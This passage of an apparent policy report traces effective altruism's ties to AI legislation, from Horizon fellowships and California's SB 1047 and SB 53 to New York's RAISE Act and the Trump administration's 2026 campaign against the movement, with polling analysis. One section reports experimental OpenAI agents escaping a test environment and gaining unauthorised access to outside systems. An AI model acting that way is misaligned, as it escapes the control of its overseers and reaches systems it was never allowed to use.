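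### Horizon in 2025 and 2026

There is no sign that the reporting or Cruz's inquiry led to a new rule requiring agencies or congressional offices to disclose who pays their fellows. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant, although some of that money may have arrived before Bordelon's article. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, through which many rich technology donors give, added millions more.

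No published count tracks placements year by year, and the available figures measure different things.

| Date | Source | Fellows | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Bordelon | More than a dozen | AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks |
| Undated | Founders Pledge | More than 50 | Everyone placed so far |
| 2025 | Washington Examiner | 15 | Congressional offices only, 9 Republican and 6 Democratic |

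These figures show no sign of a dip after October 2023, though they cannot rule one out. Founders Pledge also reported that Horizon had placed every fellow, and that all who had finished stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, so it had reason to emphasise success. An office that refused a fellow would lose a technical specialist paid by someone else. Founders Pledge quotes Cruz himself complaining that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Horizon had fellows in both parties' offices and at the conservative Heritage Foundation, so neither party had an obvious interest in ending the programme.

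The reporting returned in 2025, when the Washington Examiner repeated earlier accounts of the grant of nearly $3 million, Matheny's ties and Stretton's remarks to Bordelon about a conflict of interest. But it connected Horizon to a different policy, limiting sales of advanced chips to China. One fellow had supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the agency that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Horizon replied that it took no policy positions, and someone close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of both effective altruism and export controls.

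Another article, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, followed on 17 April 2026, five months before the Trump administration began its own campaign against effective altruism. It used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny, while in the White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 Act. Buchanan then helped design the chip export restrictions, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Matheny joined the White House.

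The Examiner acknowledged that such ties do not mean donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. By then Moskovitz had transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same Act to hire AI experts. The records support him on one point, that taxpayers rather than Moskovitz bore the cost of his salary while he was in the White House. Georgetown kept paying him, but the government reimbursed the university every month.

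## California's SB 1047 and its successors, 2024 to 2025

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm from AI. One of its three sponsoring organisations had close ties to a group that had taken millions of dollars from both Open Philanthropy and FTX. The bill was prominent and opponents often brought up such ties, so it is a good test of whether attacks by association can defeat a proposal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

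### What the bill required

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June 2024 version of the bill, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed the same computing threshold as Biden's executive order. No model known at the time was that large. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. These also included harm on that scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it.

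Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named the planned tests. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release it. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass an outside audit. The state attorney general could sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) put the maximum penalty at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, rising to 30% for later violations. Two less contentious parts of the bill protected whistleblowers and provided for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

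### Who sponsored it

In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit, sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, as well as money from FTX.

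Critics pointed to SB 1047's ties to AI safety advocates, and the bill's supporters were fairly open about them. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said the Center for AI Safety had set up the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept getting in touch. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, belongs to the rationalist community and backed the bill. He recalls that his former girlfriend once explained AI risk to Wiener, after working out her pitch in the car on the way.

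### Attacks on the bill's backers

*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 15 July 2024) reported that Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had responded to a list of the bill's effective altruist supporters with "EA just doing EA things". In August, the policy writer Dean Ball made a similar criticism at length in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name", and that "doomers" had led almost all the early AI policy groups. He also noted that Open Philanthropy had funded the campaign for more housing, one of Wiener's main causes, and presented this as a sign of long-standing influence over Wiener.

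According to the Assembly committee's list from June, the California branch of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation supported the bill, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was willing to support it if legislators amended it. This contradicts Ball's claim that almost every relevant party outside effective altruism opposed the bill. Ball also objected to the bill's contents, especially its liability rules and their effect on open-source models, and those objections did not depend on who had paid for the drafting.

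Brian Chau, who ran Alliance for the Future, described the AI safety movement as "heavily backed by billionaires like Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz" in an article for the magazine Reason, which he quotes in his newsletter, From the New World. Elsewhere in the newsletter he complained of "unscientific Doomer billionaires" paying the salaries of a co-sponsor. He repeated the link to Bankman-Fried in the week of the veto, almost two years after FTX collapsed. Chau also accused supporters of responding to pressure by changing their stated aim from slowing AI research to stopping bioterrorism. But the version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April, months before most of the criticism, already listed biological weapons.

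These attacks appeared mostly in tweets, newsletters and opinion pieces. Opponents who wrote to officials led with other arguments. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against the bill, began its August letter to Wiener by calling his goal of protecting Californians laudable and warning of lost innovation and investment. NetChoice's coalition letter, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The people trying hardest to persuade the governor seem to have thought these arguments would work better on him than attacks on effective altruism.

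### The charge against Dan Hendrycks

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety faced a more specific accusation, that he could profit from a bill his own organisation had helped to write. On 19 July the news site Pirate Wires reported that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company launched publicly three days earlier. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) argued that Gray Swan's safety tools seemed well placed to supply the data that the bill's audits would require.

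Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it was not a compliance auditor, would not design products to meet the bill's audit rules and took no position on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten values the stake at about $20 million.

The charge that Hendrycks had a personal stake in audits deserved more attention than the one about effective altruism, because such a stake is a reason to discount someone's advice on whether to require them. It was less convincing as an explanation of where the audit rule came from, since the Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested compulsory audits in April and the Assembly committee's amendments added them in June. The stake also couldn't explain Hendrycks's views on extinction, which he had publicised more than a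 year before the company's launch. He removed the conflict within a week by divesting, but Ball still used the episode in August as an example of how such conflicts arise, and Fortune recounted it in November, after the bill had failed.

Supporters of the bill had a similar complaint about Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the bill's most influential opponents. According to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, and neither her article against the bill nor the members of Congress who cited it had mentioned this. On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom named her as an adviser on AI.

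### What the decision-makers wrote

Neither committee's discussion of the bill mentions effective altruism or the Center for AI Safety's donors. In April the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill addressed nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". The committee answered by quoting Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the 2023 extinction statement. One of the bill's sponsors had organised that statement, but the committee pointed to the eminence of its signatories. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter from AI company employees warning of "human extinction", and called the bill's requirements "not onerous".

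Members of Congress seldom comment on state bills, but several California Democrats did so in August 2024. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August, she and seven other members wrote to Newsom, arguing that developers cannot completely control what users do with open-source software (Roll Call, 2024). On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) asked the speaker of the Assembly to stop the bill.

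The table compares the two letters that Lofgren sent to state legislators with the veto message, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*.

| Objection | Lofgren, 7 August | Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Newsom, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence or science is too thin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It would hold back innovation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It favours speculative harms over present ones | Yes | Yes | Only implied |
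| It would hurt open-source AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| It makes developers liable for other people's misuse | Yes | No | No |
| The federal government should act instead | No | Yes | No |
| Cost and computing power are the wrong threshold | No | No | Yes |
| Its backers are effective altruists | No | No | No |

Politicians can act on reasons they would rather not write down, so the last row cannot rule out that the scandals influenced them privately. But other passages in these texts make that less likely. Lofgren told Wiener she was confident of his good intentions, and six months earlier she had sought more money for the federal AI Safety Institute. Newsom wrote that he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", which he could have left out if he thought a discredited movement had imagined the danger.

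Critics of the AI safety network did influence the letters through their argument that a focus on extinction distracts from present harms. Lofgren called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said that it neglected discrimination and misinformation. In a footnote to the second letter, she and Eshoo wrote that congressional testimony by Emily Bender, the linguist who had rejected the 2023 pause letter, contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. The critics' argument thus appeared in an official text as a claim about evidence, without any reference to eugenics or FTX.

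### Other explanations for the veto

The legislature's votes suggest that opposition grew while the attacks were at their height. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. By Astral Codex Ten's count, the Assembly then passed it by 49 to 15, and the Senate approved the final version by 29 to 9 in August. The companies' lobbying and the congressional letters came in the same months, so they could also explain the added opposition. Even so, more than three-quarters of those voting in each chamber supported the final bill. It also seems to have been popular with the public. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%.

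The remaining figure is the governor, whom industry could reach easily. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, says the firm hired a close Newsom adviser as a lobbyist. Both accounts come from the losing side, which would rather blame money than its own reputation. Still, supporters would have been the first to notice if officials had begun avoiding them because of effective altruism.

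Newsom's main stated reason was also an industry argument. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone holds this view, but a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that smaller models "can present much greater risks" than large ones. The coalition was opposing the bill, not asking the state to regulate small models too. Newsom may not have got the argument from the coalition, but it had been in the legislative record for six months.

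Many people with no stake in attacking effective altruism feared that the bill would harm open-source AI. Li warned that it would be a "death knell" for academic research, as CalChamber (2024) reported. Mozilla, a nonprofit that wanted AI regulation, compared the bill to banning raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them. Part of this fear was out of date. In June, the Assembly committee had limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's own control, but Lofgren still warned in August that "kill switches" would destroy businesses built on other companies' models. Newsom mentioned neither open source nor kill switches in his veto message, so this objection may have mattered more to members of Congress than to him.

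Governor Newsom did mention the economy, and began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. OpenAI had warned that companies would leave the state, Fortune (2024) reported. The threat was not very convincing because, as The Nation (2024) pointed out, the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could escape it only by giving up the state's customers. But even a governor who doubted the threat could have worried about being blamed if companies left.

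Developers also feared lawsuits over what other people did with their models. Wiener replied that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, and only if the developer had skipped its safety evaluation or failed to reduce the risk. Some opponents exaggerated the legal risk. Zeff (2025) recalls in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that venture capital firms spread a rumour that the bill would send start-up founders to jail. The bill did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but only if they spent more than $100 million training a model, which hardly any start-up did.

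Among scientists, Hinton and Bengio endorsed the bill, while Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. Newsom could therefore cite respected experts in support of a veto without having to consider who had funded the bill's sponsor. Together, these pressures account for the veto well enough that attacks on the bill by association add little to the explanation.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to propose a framework for the most powerful models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. It began as a bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, the parts of SB 1047 that even Lofgren had liked, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. Wiener added rules for AI developers in July, after the working group had reported. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after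 he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models, and to follow what they publish. These risks include a model evading its developer's control. The law imposes a binding duty specific to catastrophic AI risk, which is the strictest level of policy uptake.

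The bill's ties to effective altruism were hardly weaker than SB 1047's. Wiener was again the author, and Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. Its chief executive was Nick Beckstead, who had run Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. The bill was therefore easier to connect to FTX than SB 1047 had been, but Newsom signed it.

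Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a September 2025 interview, suggests that the bill may have been more popular than SB 1047 because it was less severe.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. As passed, it was closer to SB 1047 because it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Andreessen Horowitz and technology trade groups opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53.

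| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025, with the agreed changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Guard against critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
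| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

RAISE had weaker formal ties to effective altruism, if only because organisations do not officially sponsor bills in New York. But Encode supported it, and the political climate had become more hostile by the time Hochul signed it. Zeff reported that in October the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly questioned the motives of AI safety groups.

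### What the three bills can show

SB 1047 was vetoed, but SB 53 became law even though it had the same author, two of the same sponsors and a closer personal link to FTX. This is good evidence that links to effective altruism are not enough on their own to sink a bill.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 is only weak evidence that the attacks on its sponsors had no effect. The bill dropped SB 1047's release ban, shutdown duty and most of its penalties, and it had the backing of a working group that Newsom had chosen himself. Any of these changes could have won his signature. The attacks may also have convinced Wiener earlier that a bill from these sponsors had to be mild to survive. Hochul's changes to RAISE count somewhat against this explanation, since she removed much the same provisions from a bill that no effective altruist group had formally sponsored. Both governors accepted disclosure duties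 but rejected the power to stop a release, as one would also expect if they cared mainly about the cost to the industry.

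## The campaign against effective altruism in Washington, 2025 to 2026

Most of the people who attacked effective altruism over SB 1047 were investors and newsletter writers. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, some of the movement's critics had jobs in his administration. In September 2026, Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, and the Department of War (his name for the Defense Department) posted a slogan against effective altruism. Nobody so powerful had attacked the movement before. Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI before, during and after those weeks, so some claims about the attacks' effects can be checked.

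### Sacks and the state laws, 2025

The most persistent critic was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the podcast *All-In* and spent the first year of Trump's term as his "AI czar". In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) describes the policy Sacks helped build as moving fast, removing regulation and treating China, rather than a catastrophe, as the main threat.

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems that companies like his were building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Two weeks earlier, Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported, but its main duties apply only to very large companies, so it is unlikely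 to have hurt many start-ups.

*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Sacks also calls the organisations linked to effective altruism that campaign for tougher rules part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argues that the rules they want could handicap the United States against its competitors. The phrase is partly fair, because many of these groups share a donor and Open Philanthropy paid for the first Horizon fellows in Congress. But shared funding does not show that the people who receive it are insincere or wrong.

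Trump's allies also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of the president's main budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The Senate was less united than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz had championed the ban but voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, and child-safety groups feared losing laws that protected children online. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the removal, wanted to keep her state's law against imitating musicians' voices. Few of these people were thinking about extinction. The vote is good evidence that state AI laws had defenders far outside effective altruism, but weak evidence that senators had accepted its ideas.

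Supporters of a ban failed again that autumn, when they tried to add one to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect the following month.

Officials do not seem to have made much political use of two violent incidents that the movement's opponents could have cited. In January 2025 a Border Patrol agent died in Vermont in a gunfight with two people linked to the Zizians, a small group that had come out of the rationalist community and turned bitterly against it. Federal prosecutors pursued the case as a murder. In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. In the main press accounts of the 2026 campaign, critics call effective altruism dystopian, cultish and un-American rather than violent.

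### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Trump administration's open hostility to effective altruism began with a contract dispute. Early in 2026 the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

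Hegseth blamed effective altruism by name. Forlini quotes him accusing its adherents of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". The accusation fits the dispute badly, because neither of Anthropic's exceptions depends on longtermism or a fear of extinction, and someone concerned only with civil liberties could have asked for both.

A few months later the same administration considered a policy that AI safety advocates had wanted for years. According to Basu, the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in May into considering a review of the most advanced models before their release. Officials planned to allow 90 days for each review. Sacks had left his post by then but still had direct access to Trump. He and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI and that the delay could help China catch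 up, and Trump weakened the plan.

Officials considered the reviews because of what a particular model could do and weakened them because of arguments about speed and China, so both decisions are easy to explain without any scandal. In Basu's account, nobody needed to mention effective altruism to get the plan changed.

### From the open letter to the "hoax"

On 21 July OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Two days later, two members of Congress from California introduced bills on advanced AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican partner, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American laboratories signed an open letter,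 *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automated development of AI.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, went further than the letter's signatories. On 8 September he resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he did not call it fake. Coxon believed that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

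Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger once worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, so he was not a new and independent source. But the admission was embarrassing for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. People seldom embarrass their employer to make a product look impressive, so the admission should make his warning somewhat more credible.

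Within days, laboratory heads Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk called for slower development. Meanwhile, the hosts of the *All-In* podcast spent much of an episode describing the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

Trump answered the executives on 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, by saying that people who wanted to slow AI down were a negative force. The next day he called Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at an *All-In* conference. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump told him. In posts that day, Trump compared the fear of AI destroying humanity to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and named Amodei (Stan 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him. Democrats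 called on Congress to act.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but it is a better reason to believe them, because they have little to gain by inventing a danger if strict rules would ruin their companies. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the opposite in 2025, saying it wanted regulation in order to profit from it. The two claims can't both be true of Anthropic under the same rule, though a rule could ruin one company and enrich another.

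By 15 September the administration was attacking the movement as well as the executives. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

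Effective altruists were a convenient enemy for a Republican administration before midterm elections. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which 70% of respondents leaned left, 75% were white, 69% were men, and the average age was 32. That makes them easy to caricature as a clique of young graduates. The administration also had practical reasons to resist a slowdown in AI development, because it feared losing ground to China and because a slowdown could have hurt a stock market that AI companies had pushed up.

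### The memo

In the week of 21 September a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026) that a political adviser to Trump had written it. The adviser did not work for the White House, so the news agency AFP overstates the memo's official standing when it calls it a White House memo. The memo shows what someone close to Trump wanted officials to believe, but it was not government policy.

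The adviser argued that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that its followers preferred "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists work on shrimp welfare.) The adviser's list of things that conservatives might dislike also included abortion, veganism, rights for "digital minds" and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which had collapsed almost four years earlier. The adviser did not connect Bankman-Fried to the other items.

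Amodei was the memo's main individual target. The adviser named him and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network, and called their connections "the Anthropic knot". Daniela Amodei's husband did once run Open Philanthropy. But the movement is about twelve years older than Anthropic, and both Amodeis deny belonging to it. Curi and Caputo also note that the adviser did not tie Dario Amodei directly to abortion, veganism or the other items. The adviser left readers to infer that connection, as is usual in attacks by association.

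Some of the charges describe the movement's philosophy fairly. Longtermists do think that people who don't exist yet matter enormously, and a voter may reasonably dislike that ranking. But Coxon was talking about the lives of people alive now, and objections to the movement's other views, such as its concern for shrimp, don't change the fact that agents escaped in July.

The one sign that reputation affected access comes from an anonymous senior official, who told Curi and Caputo that Anthropic staff had asked months earlier about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and that White House officials had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". This is a rare example of an official giving a reason for keeping someone out, but the reason was Amodei's personality rather than his supposed movement. Amodei's opponents had no trouble getting access. Sacks co-chairs the president's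 science council, whose members include the investor Marc Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and another *All-In* host.

Trump's allies thought effective altruism would restrict the AI industry, but the movement also had critics outside Trump's camp. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs about AI safety are "bullshit". In October, Gyauch-Lewis, who thought the movement served the AI industry's owners, attacked it from the left in The New Republic as a philosophy that Silicon Valley's rich had adopted to justify hoarding wealth.

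### Was the alarm coordinated?

On 29 October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published a detailed version of the *All-In* hosts' charge. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged that effective altruists had exploited the July incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

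Part of the case rests on timing and money. Lieu and Obernolte introduced their bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors for 2025 and 2026 and first among Obernolte's. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so these rankings count money from employees and political action committees. They are weak evidence of why either man acted, because both were interested in the subject well before that election cycle. Lieu signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and Obernolte asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute in early 2024. Obernolte's bill was also an amended version of an earlier one, so he can't have invented it in response to the incident.

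The rest concerns the people behind the employees' letter. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, supported it, and the organisers said so openly. Wang traced Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, through their careers and donations:

| Person | Link offered as evidence | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedley | Has had an account on the effective altruism forum since 2015 and spoke at a conference in 2016 | Shows membership, not a plan |
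| Hedley | Was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund | Worked there from 2024 to 2025, after the Future Fund had closed |
| Adler | Worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | The institute promotes technological progress |
| Adler | Gave in April to a political committee financed mainly by a group that Anthropic funds | Gave three months before the incident |

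Hedley has real links to effective altruism and Adler has weaker ones, but these links don't show that the two men planned a campaign before July. AI safety is a small field with few donors, so its members would have employers and funders in common whether they had plotted together or had all been alarmed by the same event. Messages about a planned campaign, or a draft of the letter from before the incident, would be much stronger evidence.

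Collecting 1,300 signatures in a week certainly took some coordination. But organising a letter is a normal political activity, and it doesn't make the signatories insincere. They worked for the companies they wanted to slow down. Wang's method would also cast doubt on his own newspaper, which Sacks once edited.

The other side was organised too. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers were probably paid over more than a year to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not disclose payment. One post that disclosed it named Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Model Republic's publisher, the Midas Project, campaigns against AI companies, and much of the article's evidence is also circumstantial.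 Sacks's support for a midterm election effort is better established. Basu reports that he gave his blessing to an operation worth more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI policies and punish candidates who favoured tougher rules.

### Whether the attacks raised concern

Forlini wrote on 23 September that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cited the Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. The poll can't support that claim. Politico's pollster questioned 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Some answered before Trump's "hoax" posts on the 14th, and few had probably had time to absorb the attacks on effective altruism. There was also no earlier result from the same question to compare with the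 63%.

Quinnipiac University's polling allows a better comparison, because it asked the same question in March and September. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. By September the figures were 53% and 34%, a change well within sampling error. On this measure, neither the summer's alarming news nor the administration's attacks had much effect, though the question was about daily life, not extinction.

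The September poll did include a question about extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% were concerned, but its question was about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth", a much narrower possibility than a potential threat. The wording alone could explain much of the difference.

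British opinion also suggests that Trump was not the main cause of the worry. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising concern in a country where he was not campaigning against effective altruism, and links its new figures to that week's warnings about AI. After polling voters in early summer, the American magazine The Argument discussed how opinion might change, and one participant worried that only a crisis would make people care more about AI. The July incident was a modest crisis of that kind, and it came before Trump's remarks in September.

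### Whether they moved only partisans

The available polls show the two parties moving apart, which can happen even when the national average stays level. They also show that much of the gap predates the September campaign.

| Fieldwork | Question | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% | −3 |
| Before September 2026 | YouGov: concerned that a technology will end humanity | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | 9 |
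| 22 to 28 June 2026 | Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | Democrats 56% | Republicans 49% | 7 |
| 2026 | YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Politico: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
| 18 to 21 September 2026 | YouGov: the risks of AI are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |

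The 24-point gap in the last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), the only poll in the table conducted entirely after the attacks began. Comparing it with the 10-point gap in Politico's poll a few days earlier doesn't show that Trump moved his voters, because YouGov counted only people who called the risks "very serious", while Politico also counted those who saw a moderate risk. A Republican who was moderately worried throughout would be included in Politico's 60% but not in YouGov's 29%.

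The two YouGov results on AI ending humanity are easier to compare. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows liberal concern rising by 19 points from 2023 and conservative concern falling by one. If conservatives would otherwise have followed liberals, something kept their concern about 20 points lower than it would have been. Trump's attitude to AI is an obvious possible explanation, but he had favoured fast development for much of the more than three years covered, so the September campaign can explain at most a small part of the difference.

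Liberals may also have moved because Trump embraced the industry, which gave people who dislike him a new reason to distrust it. Basu reports that people inside the AI laboratories feared that warnings about catastrophe would come to look like anti-Trump politics. Advocates would then gain supporters who already opposed the government and lose the Republicans they needed to pass a law.

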